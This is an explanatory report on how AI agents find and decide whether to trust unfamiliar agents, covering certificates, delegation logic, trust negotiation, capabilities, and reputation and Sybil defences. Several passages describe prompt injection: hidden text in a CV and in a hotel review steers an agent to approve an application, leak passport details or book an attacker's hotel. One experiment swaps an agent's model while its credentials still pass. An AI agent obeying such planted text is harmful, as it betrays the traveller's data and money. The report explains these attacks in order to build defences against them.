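# How AI agents find, and decide whether to trust, agents they have never dealt with

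## The problem of dealing with an unknown agent

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions for someone, such as calling other programs or asking other agents to do work. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The model plans a step, the surrounding code carries it out, and the result goes back to the model to plan the next one. Sometimes a step involves dealing with an agent that belongs to someone else. If the two agents have had no earlier contact, each needs some basis for deciding whether to hand over money, data or a task.

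A traveller might ask an agent, T, to book two nights in Lisbon. T looks for a hotel's booking agent and finds H. H quotes a price, T accepts, and H passes the payment to P, a third company's payment agent. None of the three agents has dealt with the others before.

Most companies do not yet make transactions like this. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026. They found that companies rarely connected agents to one another deliberately, and that agents facing the public mostly did narrow jobs under strict limits. But parts of the example already exist. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete a purchase, and the merchant and the banks can each see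 that an agent did it. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, though people still negotiate on the suppliers' behalf.

### Five questions

Before T commits the traveller's money, it needs answers to five questions:

1. Where is H? T needs to find an agent that offers the right rooms, and its address. This is discovery.
2. Is this really H? Someone else may be answering at that address, or using H's name. Proving who is at the other end is authentication.
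3. Whom does H act for? It could be the hotel, a reseller or a fraudster.
4. What may each side do? H may have authority to quote prices but none to take deposits, and T may have a spending limit. Deciding this is authorization.
5. Will H behave well? It might overcharge, leak the traveller's passport number or take the money and book nothing.

These are separate questions about trust, and answering one does not answer the next. A search result gives T an address, but anyone can publish one. Proof that H is the agent it claims to be does not show who is behind it. Even if the hotel is behind H, H may exceed what the hotel allowed, or stay within those limits and still serve the traveller badly.

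Authorization needs to be checked more than once. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a design named SAGA that treats permission to contact an agent separately from permission for each later request. A hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues shows why the later checks matter. A company authorizes its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, notices the mistake partway through several days of negotiation, and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one, even though both sides know exactly whom they are dealing with.

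### Keys, certificates and tokens

Most of the tools for answering the authentication question come from cryptography. H's operator generates two matching numbers, a secret key and a public key, and gives out only the public key. H can use the secret key to compute a digital signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. T can confirm that H currently holds the secret key by asking H to sign a fresh random number and checking the signature.

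This works only if T has the right public key for H, but T has never dealt with H. T can get the key from a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. T can check the issuer's signature if it already holds the issuer's public key and accepts that key without further proof. A key accepted this way is called a trust anchor. Web browsers come with a list of trust anchors, whose issuers are known as certificate authorities. The name in a web certificate is normally a domain name, the readable name of a site. The Domain Name System (DNS), a directory spread over many servers, translates domain names into the numerical addresses that computers use.

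T learns less from a valid certificate than many people assume. Let's Encrypt, for example, issues free certificates after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Such a certificate ties a key to the domain and carries no information about who runs the site, its reputation or its safety. Aas (2015) set out Let's Encrypt's position in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*. He argued that certificate authorities could not police safety well, because they see little of a site's content, the content changes faster than certificates do, and an applicant rejected by one authority can go to a laxer one. Let's Encrypt did at first screen applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites, but it stopped in January 2019. A fraudster who registers a domain that resembles the hotel's can therefore get a valid certificate for it, and a false H will pass T's check.

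An agent's identity is harder to prove than a person's. People prove who they are with something they are, have or know, and these are all tied to one body that is hard to copy. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, says that agents have none of these properties, which is slightly too strong because an agent's software can hold a secret key. But a signature made with that key shows only that the signer had the key, so a second copy of H, or a thief with H's key, could produce an equally valid one.

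An agent usually shows whom it acts for and what it may do by presenting an access token. This is a piece of data, normally short-lived, that a service accepts as evidence of permission to do certain things. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts two ways in which an agent can present itself. In impersonation, T logs in as the traveller, and the hotel cannot tell that it is dealing with software. In delegation, the token names both the traveller, who gave the authority, and T, which uses it. The hotel then has a record that the traveller authorised T, although the token cannot show that the traveller would have wanted this particular room.

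None of this verifies the software behind the key. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested this gap in a simulation of agents from different organisations. In one attack, they replaced an agent's language model but kept its key and certificate. Every identity check still passed, and nothing stopped the attack in any trial. When the system also compared the running model with the one its operator had approved, it stopped the attack every time. This kind of check is called attestation, meaning evidence of what software is running. The simulation ran as a single process that could look up the model directly, whereas a real T would need evidence from a machine that H's operator controls. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the gap exists than that attestation would close it in practice. Attestation also doesn't answer the last of T's questions, because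 an approved model can still behave badly.

### Tools and other agents

Agents need common message formats as well as keys, and two open protocols matter most here. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. A developer makes data available through an MCP server, and an AI application connects to the server as a client (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. *LAP* (2026), a paper on a related protocol for laboratory instruments, reports that Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and Google released A2A in April 2025, and that both companies have since transferred their protocols to the Linux Foundation.

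The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* assigns tools to MCP and other agents to A2A because the two interact differently. A tool takes structured input and returns structured output, often in a single exchange. An agent keeps track of a task over many exchanges, asks questions and negotiates. T might use MCP to read the traveller's calendar and A2A to negotiate with H. It would find H through H's Agent Card, a file in which an A2A agent describes itself. H might use MCP to query the hotel's room database. The A2A Project lists a travel-planning agent that coordinates with hotel booking agents as one use of A2A.

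The distinction between tools and agents is not sharp, though. The same page says that an agent could offer some of its skills as MCP resources. T's software might then treat H as a tool, with whatever lighter precautions its developers thought a tool deserved, even though a stranger's language model was producing the answers.

### What trust can rest on

The difficulty of the five questions depends on what the parties already share. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

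In the simplest setting, one organisation runs every agent. If a single travel company operated T, H and P, it could keep its own list of agents, issue their keys, inspect their configurations and switch any of them off. It would trust each agent because it knew where that agent came from. Errors could still spread from one agent to the next, but the company would have the authority to intervene anywhere.

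A federation has several organisations and one set of rules. Suppose the traveller's app, the hotel and the payment company have all joined a booking marketplace. An agreement sets out their obligations, who bears a loss and how they settle disputes, and shared infrastructure can supply identities, message formats and monitoring. Trust is mediated, because the app relies on the marketplace having admitted the hotel's agent and on some recourse if that agent cheats. However, the app's operator cannot inspect the hotel's agent or reverse a completed payment on its own, and recourse is slow because it depends on contracts and courts.

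The open network has no common authority, and trust exists there only where it has been verified. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as possibly hostile, however cooperative it seems, because a hostile agent can easily fake a record of good behaviour. An organisation that still wants to operate there can limit its agent to narrow tasks in which a hostile agent could gain little, or it can adopt voluntary standards for identity and reputation and look for others that have done the same. Reid and colleagues consider the technical standards for agent credentials mature, but say there is no widely trusted issuer to make the credentials meaningful. They name Let's Encrypt as the closest model for such an issuer. Aas's argument suggests that an agent version of Let's Encrypt would help one agent confirm another's identity, but not whether it behaves well.

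The setting depends on the pair of agents, so one booking can involve two settings. T and H may both be members of the marketplace while P is outside it. H might also send T a link to a payment page outside the marketplace. If T follows it, T is on the open network while its operator still assumes that the marketplace's rules apply. Reid and colleagues call this substrate escape, and their remedy is to let an agent connect only to services on a fixed list. That is a sound precaution for a marketplace agent, but it also rules out most dealings with strangers.

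### Why a genuine message can still do harm

Much of the above would apply to ordinary web services, which have dealt with strangers for decades. A booking site receives a form with dates, a room type and a card number, and fixed code handles each field. An agent can instead receive a paragraph of free text, and a language model works out what to do about it, so the text may change what the agent does next.

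Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. David C's December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the system does. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which attackers slipped commands into form fields. Engineers fixed it by specifying in advance which part of a query is command and which part is data. A language model enforces no such boundary. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully eliminated.

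In the booking, suppose an attacker has planted an instruction in a guest review, and H copies the review into its reply to T. H signs the reply with its own key. The certificate is valid, H acts for the hotel, and H is allowed to message T, so T's checks all pass. T then reads an instruction to send the traveller's passport details somewhere else. The signature guarantees that the reply, including the harmful text, arrived exactly as H sent it. Nguyen and Husain state that their attestation check does not defend against instructions hidden in a request's data. How often models act on such text has to be tested by experiment.

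One response is to limit what the agent can do after reading another party's text. David C passes on a simple rule from a discussion among developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent that summarises email from strangers can still do its job under this rule. T cannot fully follow it, because its job is to spend the traveller's money based on what H writes. T has to keep some authority after reading H's text, and the practical questions are how much and whether ordinary code outside the model enforces the limit.

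Harm can also occur without an attacker. Two honest agents can exchange signed messages in an agreed format and still interpret a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" differently. Reid and colleagues point out that this failure is silent, since each agent proceeds on its own interpretation.

### What the evidence can show

Different kinds of evidence on T's problem support different kinds of claims. Formal theory can prove what T may conclude from a signed statement, or how far a reputation system can resist fake identities. A proof applies to every agent that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether H and P meet them. Published protocol designs show what a careful T could check, but not whether developers build those checks or turn them on.

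Controlled experiments show what particular models did in particular set-ups, but their figures generalize poorly to other models and set-ups. Nguyen and Husain found that some models refused an attack that others carried out, so a defence tested on a single model can look better than it is. Measurements of deployed systems show how common a practice or weakness is among the agents that researchers can reach from outside.

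Reports of vulnerabilities and breaches are the most direct evidence of harm. A vulnerability report shows that a failure is possible, and a breach report shows that one happened and how far it spread. Neither kind of report gives a failure rate, because nobody counts the transactions that went well. Reid and colleagues also note that public incident databases include harms only once they are public, so the failures that companies find and fix internally are mostly missing.

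## What logic says signed credentials can establish

In the Lisbon booking, P receives a request, validly signed with H's key, to charge the traveller €300. P has never dealt with H, T or the traveller, so it has to work out from signed statements alone whether the traveller authorised the charge.

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, gave a logic for this kind of problem. It deals with parties, which can be people, companies, machines or keys, and with the statements they make. Its central relation is "speaks for", which they write as A ⇒ B. If A speaks for B, then P may treat anything A says as though B had said it. Two rules do most of the work:

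- **Speaks for:** if A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s.
- **Handoff:** if A says that B ⇒ A, then B ⇒ A.

A could get the same effect as the handoff rule by repeating whatever B asked it to say, so the rule grants less than it seems to. Combining the two rules gives a third, which lets authority pass along a chain. If D already speaks for A, and D says that B speaks for A, then A says so too, and B does speak for A.

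### A proof that P should accept the charge

Suppose the traveller's bank issues certificates for its customers' keys. The traveller has signed a statement giving authority to T, and T has signed another passing that authority to H. P can then reason as follows.

| Line | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank's key ⇒ traveller | Assumed: P accepts the bank as a trust anchor |
| 2 | Bank's key says (traveller's key ⇒ traveller) | Assumed, once the signature checks |
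| 3 | Traveller's key ⇒ traveller | Proved from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Traveller's key says (T's key ⇒ traveller) | Assumed, once the signature checks |
| 5 | T's key ⇒ traveller | Proved from 3 and 4 |
| 6 | T's key says (H's key ⇒ traveller) | Assumed, once the signature checks |
| 7 | H's key ⇒ traveller | Proved from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | H's key says "charge €300" | Assumed, once the signature checks |
| 9 | Traveller says "charge €300" | Proved from 7 and 8 |
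| 10 | The traveller may spend from this account | Assumed: P's access rule |
| 11 | P accepts the charge | Follows from 9 and 10 |

Six of the eleven lines are assumptions, and some of them assume a lot. Line 1 gives the bank more power than it seems to, because a bank that can vouch for the traveller's key can also vouch for a key of its own as the traveller's, and then spend as the traveller. Lampson and colleagues accept this as part of trusting an issuer.

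Lines 2, 4, 6 and 8 depend on signatures. P can check the signatures' arithmetic, but the logic cannot prove that a key "said" something, so this is an assumption. The logic also cannot detect a stolen key, because line 4 is about T's key and not about whoever holds it.

Lampson and colleagues also left timeliness out of the formal theory, so the proof works equally well if someone sends P the same signed request twice. P needs a separate record of the charges it has already made. Expiry dates help with old authority, since a conclusion is valid only until the first of its premises expires. For faster cancellation, the design has an offline issuer sign long-lived certificates and an online server add a countersignature that expires quickly. P needs both signatures, so someone who takes over the server can delay a cancellation but cannot create a new identity.

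Line 7 is also a problem because it lets H's key say anything in the traveller's name, so H could cancel the traveller's flight. The general handoff rule is too strong in other settings too, as its inventors acknowledge, using groups as their example. If every member of a booking marketplace speaks for the marketplace, any member can admit a stranger.

One remedy is to narrow the relation, so that H's key speaks for the traveller only about charges up to €300 for this booking. The proof has the same structure. Another is to use a compound party, "H for the traveller", which keeps both names on the request. Lampson and colleagues require the traveller's side to grant this role and H to accept it, because both put their authority behind what H then says. P's access rule can allow "H for the traveller" to request a charge and nothing else. The protocols determine how real tokens carry such limits.

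Wobber, Abadi and colleagues showed that the logic is practical enough to run by building a system that used its formal rules to check credentials (*Authentication in the Taos Operating System*, 1994).

### Finding an issuer in common

Line 1 assumed that P already accepts an issuer for the traveller. Between strangers this is often the hardest line to get.

In a hierarchy, issuers form a tree. To check a stranger's key, P starts from a nearby issuer, climbs until it reaches one whose branches include the stranger, and then descends. Each issuer on the path signs a certificate for the next, and P has to trust all of them. If the stranger is on a distant branch, the path runs through the root, so everyone who deals with distant strangers depends on whoever runs the root.

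PGP, a program for secure email, has no official issuers and relies instead on a "web of trust" that nobody controls. Any user can sign another user's key and so act as an introducer. Each user decides how far to trust each introducer and how many signatures are enough. A sceptical user might require signatures from two fully trusted introducers, while another might accept one such signature, or two from marginally trusted introducers.

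In *Decentralized Trust Management* (1996), Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy thought neither a single tree of issuers nor a web of trust was good enough for commerce. A single tree pushes competitors into trusting each other's issuers, at least indirectly. In a web of trust, the recipient of a signed message may find no introducer who knows the sender, and the sender can't tell in advance whether a signature will be accepted. The web of trust's problems seem worse for agents like T and H, which may have no acquaintances in common.

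### Asking about the request instead of the requester

Blaze and colleagues also questioned why P needs a name at all. The proof above goes from a key to a name and then, in line 10, from the name to a permission. Certificates cover only the first step. Every application has to build the second itself, and a mistake there can do as much damage as a false certificate.

Trust management replaces the question of who is making a request with the narrower question of whether the credentials supplied satisfy the policy for that request. PolicyMaker, a prototype trust management system, takes a local policy, a set of credentials and a description of the proposed action. Each policy statement or credential authorises certain keys for any action that passes a filter, a small program. PolicyMaker approves the request if it can find a chain from the local policy to the requesting keys in which every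 filter accepts the action.

In one example, a company's policy accepts its security office's key for company business. The security office has signed a credential allowing any three directors together to approve purchase orders of up to $1,000,000, and the personnel office has certified each director's key. An order for $800,000 signed by three directors goes through because all the filters accept it. With only two signatures it would fail, however senior the two directors were.

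P could use such a policy to accept charges of up to €500 from any key the traveller's bank has authorised for the account, without ever learning the traveller's name.

PolicyMaker's credentials can only add authority. This is useful when the requester chooses which credentials to send, because it cannot gain anything by holding one back. But it also means a credential cannot be used to revoke a key. A policy therefore has to require fresh confirmation from a revocation service that the key is still valid, and it can require more recent confirmation when more money is involved.

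Blaze and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyMaker doesn't interpret the meaning of the actions it approves, and that a badly written filter can permit things its author never intended. The advantage is that the mistakes are in a few places where someone can look for them.

### When both sides want to see credentials first

All of this assumes that H will show P or T whatever they ask for, but some credentials are private. T may hold a signed copy of the traveller's identity details and have good reason not to send it to an unknown hotel.

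*Automated Trust Negotiation* (Winsborough, Seamons and Jones, 2000) deals with this by giving each credential its own access policy, which lists what the other side must show first. The two sides then take turns showing credentials. Suppose T shows its booking-app membership to anyone, but the traveller's identity only to licensed hotels. H shows its licence only to members of the app, and won't confirm a room without seeing the guest's identity. T sends the membership, H sends the licence, and T sends the identity.

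In this exchange each side sends every credential it is currently free to send, which Winsborough and colleagues call the eager strategy. They proved that it succeeds whenever any permitted order of disclosure would. If the side with fewer credentials holds n of them, the exchange takes at most 2(n + 1) messages, which is four in this case. The drawback is that T would also send any other unlocked credential it held, relevant or not.

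Their parsimonious strategy starts with requests and works backwards. H asks for the identity, T asks for the licence, and H asks for the membership, which T can show freely. The two sides start disclosing credentials only then. If the requests never reach a credential that one side can show freely, both stop without having disclosed any. But the requests can leak information, since asking for a hotel licence suggests that T has something it shows only to hotels. *PRUNES* (2000) describes another strategy, which discloses no irrelevant credentials. In the worst case, the amount of communication it requires grows with the square of the number of credentials.

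Now suppose T's operator decides to show even the membership only to licensed hotels. T waits for the licence and H waits for the membership. Each side holds everything the other wants, and either policy would be sensible by itself, but no strategy that respects both can make progress, so one operator has to relax a policy. The completeness proof doesn't apply here because it covers only cases in which some permitted order of disclosure exists. Winsborough and colleagues point out that a client which protects all its credentials with a single policy is especially prone to this deadlock, since it answers every request with the same counter-request.

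*Towards Practical Automated Trust Negotiation* (Winsborough and Li, 2002) later criticised work in the field for unrealistic assumptions about how parties write and store credentials. The deadlock comes from the policies, so it doesn't depend on those details.

### Why trust does not follow the signatures

"Speaks for" is transitive, so if A speaks for B and B speaks for C, then A speaks for C. But if P trusts T and T trusts H, it doesn't follow that P should trust H.

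In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, a 1996 workshop paper, Christianson and Harbison (1997) argued that trust is not transitive. They objected to any account of trust in which B can add to A's trust assumptions without A's agreement or even knowledge. Christianson (2013) gives the argument in more detail in *Living in an Impossible World*. He says that Alice trusts Bob about a claim if, whenever she believes Bob asserts it, she believes it herself. Suppose Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carol, and Carol tells Alice something. It may seem to follow that Alice should believe it, because Bob would believe it if he knew what Carol had said, and Alice trusts Bob's judgement.

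The mistake is in the first step, because Carol spoke to Alice and might have said something else to Bob. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol keeps a backup of Bob's secret key. She gives Alice a message for Bob that states what his key is. Bob knows this message really means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice ends up with a false belief, although Bob has told her nothing and Carol has done what Bob wanted.

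This example is rather contrived, and adding a premise that Carol tells everyone the same thing would repair the proof. But Alice then has to decide whether to accept that premise, which is what Christianson and Harbison wanted. A second example is closer to ordinary business. Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has serviced his car well. Bob is honest, and his own trust in Carol is justified, but Carol served him well because she is attracted to him, and Alice gets worse service. In the same way, T might sincerely recommend H after years of good treatment that H gives only to large customers.

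Josang and Pope, in *Semantic Constraints for Trust Transitivity*, are more favourable to transitive trust, but they too require a trust network to meet certain conditions before the inference is valid. So the dispute is mostly about whether to treat trust as transitive by default. For an agent dealing with strangers, the safer default is surely that trust stops at the party P chose to trust, unless P has a reason to extend it.

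Exposure to harm passes down a chain of trust. If P relies on a bank, and the bank relies on an outside firm to check its customers' identities, a careless check at that firm can cost P money. P's exposure therefore grows with every link, whether or not P has grounds for confidence in the new party. Christianson calls a similar relation reliance, and also says that it passes down the chain. Security engineers sometimes appear to say that trust itself does too. A slide from a Columbia University talk, headed *Transitive Trust*, states that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it, but the slide is about exposure to harm.

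Signatures don't supply those grounds. Line 6 of the proof establishes that T's key passed authority to H, but not that T knew anything about H's honesty or was competent to judge it. Blaze and colleagues make the same point about PGP signatures, which, like web certificates, certify only the link between a key and a name. *Trusting in Computer Systems* (Harbison, 1997) describes trust as a substitute for knowledge. In those terms, the proof lets P know who signed what, but P still has to trust H about the rest.

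### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm when P has identified everyone correctly and each party holds real authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard example, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

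Better authentication would not have helped, because the operating system already knew which program was making the request, and that program did have permission to write in the directory. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the operators and the user, and no way to specify which one it was using. Checking file names would not have solved this either, since users sometimes had legitimate reasons to write in that directory and the list of sensitive files kept changing. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

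Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The operators give the compiler a capability for the statistics file. A user who wants debugging output has to supply a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses that capability to write the output. A user who has no capability for the billing file therefore cannot make the compiler write debugging output to it. *The Confused Deputy*, a University of Texas lecture that borrows Hardy's title, gives a modern version in which the launching program opens the output file and passes the compiler the open file instead of its name.

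P is in much the same position as the compiler. Suppose P can issue refunds on behalf of every hotel it serves. H asks P to refund booking 4471, which belongs to another hotel, and to send the money to an account H controls. P knows that the request comes from H, and the bank knows that the refund order comes from P, which may issue refunds, but the other hotel still loses the money. P could check who owns the booking, but its developers would have to remember to add such a check for every kind of request. If each booking instead has its own refund capability, P can require that capability with the request and use it to issue the refund. H then cannot get booking 4471 refunded, because it was never given the capability for that booking.

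*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves that access control and capability systems differ fundamentally, not just in notation. But capabilities work only if P uses the authority that came with the request. If P's language model holds capabilities for many bookings and chooses which one to use based on H's free text, that text may lead it to use the wrong one. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will increase the number of confusable deputies, and recommends capabilities as the remedy. For this to work, ordinary code has to tie each capability to its request.

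### What the key holder meant

A proof like the one in the table assumes that a key holder means what it signs. Lampson and colleagues acknowledge that when their logic derives "A says s", A may never have seen s. The formula means only that others can proceed as though A had said it.

For an agent, the two can differ widely. Suppose a planted review leads T's model to book a different hotel, run by the attacker, for €290. T's software signs the handoff, the attacker's agent signs the request, and the amount is within the traveller's limit. Every line of the proof still holds with the new hotel's key in place of H's. P correctly derives that the traveller says "charge €290", although the traveller has never heard of the hotel.

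Lampson and colleagues show how a machine can sign on behalf of a particular program, which it identifies by a short digest of the program's code. Such attestation does not close this gap, because T is running exactly the software its operator approved.

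## What theory says about reputation and fake identities

Signatures can show P which keys authorised a charge, but they don't answer T's last question, which is how H will behave once it has the traveller's money. T has never dealt with H, so its evidence has to come from agents that have. A reputation system collects their reports and turns them into a score.

Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, modelled an agent's trust in another as a number the agent computes, from −1 to just under 1. The agent cooperates if that number, adjusted for the situation, exceeds a threshold that rises with the risk. Later work concentrated on where the number should come from when the two agents have never met.

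### Turning reports into a score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, took the number from statistics. If H has r good reports and s bad ones, its expected rate of good conduct is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The calculation starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each report then updates this distribution, which is a beta distribution, and H's score is its average. H scores 0.5 with no reports, and 9/12, or 0.75, with 8 good reports and 2 bad ones.

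Now suppose H's operator invents 90 more good reports. The score rises to 99/102, or 0.97. The formula assumes that the reports are genuine and independent of one another, but it includes no check for either. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and by making some honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

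Jøsang and Ismail's method offers some protection. It can give more weight to reports about large transactions, so that a hundred trivial sales don't outweigh one serious complaint. It can also give less weight to reports from accounts with poor reputations, and under their formula a reporter with no good record has no influence. Ninety new accounts would then add nothing to H's score. But if the system accepts reporters' scores without checking how they were earned, the fake accounts can raise each other's scores before they praise H.

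### Weighing the reporters

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), dealt with this by computing everyone's score at once. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where malicious members answered requests with corrupted files. The scores satisfy

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

- **t** is the list of scores, one for each agent, which add up to 1.
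- **C** is the table of ratings. Agent i subtracts its bad dealings with j from its good ones, counts a negative result as zero, and divides by its total for all agents. The entry cᵢⱼ is therefore the share of i's trust that goes to j, and no agent can gain influence by handing out enormous ratings.
- **Cᵀ** is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying it by t adds up the ratings each agent receives, weighted by the raters' own scores.
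- **p** divides a total weight of 1 among agents that the designers trust in advance, and gives everyone else zero. An agent with no good dealings of its own uses p as its ratings.
- **a** is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight p gets.

The scores appear on both sides of the formula because each depends on the others. A computer can find them by starting from p and applying the formula repeatedly until the numbers settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 members. Each score in t is also the share of time a walker would spend at that agent if, at each step, they jumped back to a pre-trusted agent with probability a and otherwise followed the ratings to another agent.

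Take three agents, T, F and G, and let a be 0.2. One fraudster runs both F and G, which give all their trust to each other. T has had no good dealings with either. The scores then depend entirely on which agents the designers trust in advance:

| Trusted in advance | T | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| T only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All three equally | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| F only | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

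F and G's ratings of each other are the same in every row. Even in the top row, one honest booking from F to T would be enough to change the scores substantially. All of T's trust would go to F, because T has had no other good dealings. The scores would become 0.20 for T, 0.44 for F and 0.36 for G, although G has never served anyone. In a large network, T would divide its trust among many agents, so the fraudster would gain much less, but by the same mechanism.

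Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust needs pre-trusted members, and that these members must not belong to a colluding group. In their simulations, collusion sharply raised malicious members' scores when there were no pre-trusted members. When 40% of members colluded, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Honest mistakes accounted for around half of that 10%.

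Malicious members did better when they sent good files half the time, which made 28% of downloads bad. The attack was more efficient still when some malicious members always sent good files and gave all their trust to others that always sent bad ones. This exploits EigenTrust's assumption that members who provide honest files will probably also give honest ratings. Christianson's objection to transitive trust applies directly here.

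Kamvar and colleagues also describe an attack that EigenTrust does not address, in which a member sends one virus in every hundred files and otherwise behaves perfectly. T would face the same problem with an agent that handled ninety-nine small bookings honestly and stole the deposit on the hundredth.

### Can a stranger prove it is only one stranger?

So far the fraudster has needed extra identities, and the defences depend on how hard those identities are to get. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asked whether a computer can tell over a network that two strangers are separate parties. He assumed favourable conditions for the defender, in which every message arrives, nobody can block anyone else, and the cryptography works. Even then, the computer can learn about strangers only from a trusted authority, its own tests, or other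 strangers. Douceur analysed the case where there is no trusted authority.

T could test each identity by setting it a puzzle that takes some computing power to solve within a short time limit. But a fraudster with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest agent can pass as 1,000 agents. If T makes the puzzles harder, it shuts out the weakest honest agents first. T also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise a fraudster can solve the puzzle for one identity, then reuse the same machine for the next, and create any number of identities this way.

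Vouching makes it even easier to get fake identities accepted. Suppose T accepts any identity that ten accepted identities vouch for. A fraudster who gets ten identities past the tests can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even a fraudster with a single weak machine can get many identities accepted if the honest agents run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest agents, it can present a different name to each group of ten, one group after another, and end up with 100 names that T will accept.

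Douceur concluded that, to prevent fake identities, a system without an authority needs participants with nearly equal resources, tests that everyone runs at once, and more participants vouching for each newcomer than there are faulty participants. He considered these conditions unrealistic for any large network, and an open network of agents seems especially unlikely to meet them.

The result doesn't cover systems that have an authority, and many rely on one implicitly. Douceur's examples include networks that identify members by internet address, and so rely on the body that allocates addresses. Agents that identify themselves by domain name similarly rely on the domain system, but a fraudster can still buy a hundred domains. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no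 method for ensuring this.

### Why newcomers have to pay

An agent can also use a new name to escape a bad reputation. If H has 2 good reports and 8 bad ones, the beta formula gives it a score of 0.25. Under a new name, it would score 0.5. Lowering the starting score removes the temptation to switch names, but it also gives honest newcomers an undeserved bad reputation.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved that when people can easily change names, the loss from distrusting newcomers is largely unavoidable. In each round of their model, players meet in random pairs, and some players leave and are replaced. Two players who cooperate get 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim gets −1. If both cheat, both get 0. Everyone can see the history attached to every name.

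If names are permanent, a simple rule sustains full cooperation: cooperate with everybody except those who broke the rule in the last round. A player who cheats gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, when the partner cheats in return. Cheating therefore brings no net gain as long as at least half the players stay from one round to the next. If players can change names freely, the rule no longer sustains cooperation, because a player can cheat, change its name, be welcomed as a newcomer, and cheat again.

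Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by letting established players cheat them at first so that they can become established themselves. Changing names then leaves a player as badly off as being punished. However, when a newcomer meets an established player, their combined payoff is 1 instead of 2, and this loss falls on honest newcomers as well as on cheats who have changed names.

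In theory, everyone could avoid this by welcoming newcomers but refusing to cooperate ever again once anyone cheats. One malicious player, or one accidental mistake, would then end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that when occasional mistakes are possible in a large population, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than requiring dues from newcomers. For H, the dues might be charging a lower price or accepting payment only after the guest has left.

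EigenTrust has the same problem. New members start with a score of 0, so the system sends 10% of downloads to members with that score to give them a chance to earn a higher one. An attacker who creates thousands of names can fill this group, take most of its traffic and discard each name after sending one bad file. Honest newcomers are then so outnumbered that they are almost never chosen.

### Scores that fake agents cannot raise

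Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so relabelling the agents leaves the scores unchanged (Traupman).

A fraudster can defeat any symmetric reputation function by copying the whole network. Suppose the best-rated agent is B. The fraudster creates a fake copy of every agent and has the copies rate one another exactly as the originals do. The fake B then has the same pattern of ratings around it as the real B, so a symmetric function gives both the same score, even though no honest agent has rated any of the fakes.

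T can break the tie by measuring reputation from its own position, or from agents it already trusts. EigenTrust does this through its choice of p, but the example with F and G shows that breaking the symmetry isn't enough by itself. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which asymmetric functions based on paths and flows are Sybil-proof.

A flow-based score limits how much trust can flow between two agents to the number of good dealings they have had. Suppose T has had 5 good bookings through an agent B, and B has had 3 with F. At most 3 units of trust can flow from T through B to F, so F's score is 3. F can create 1,000 fake agents that all praise it, but T's trust can reach those agents only through F, so F's score stays at 3.

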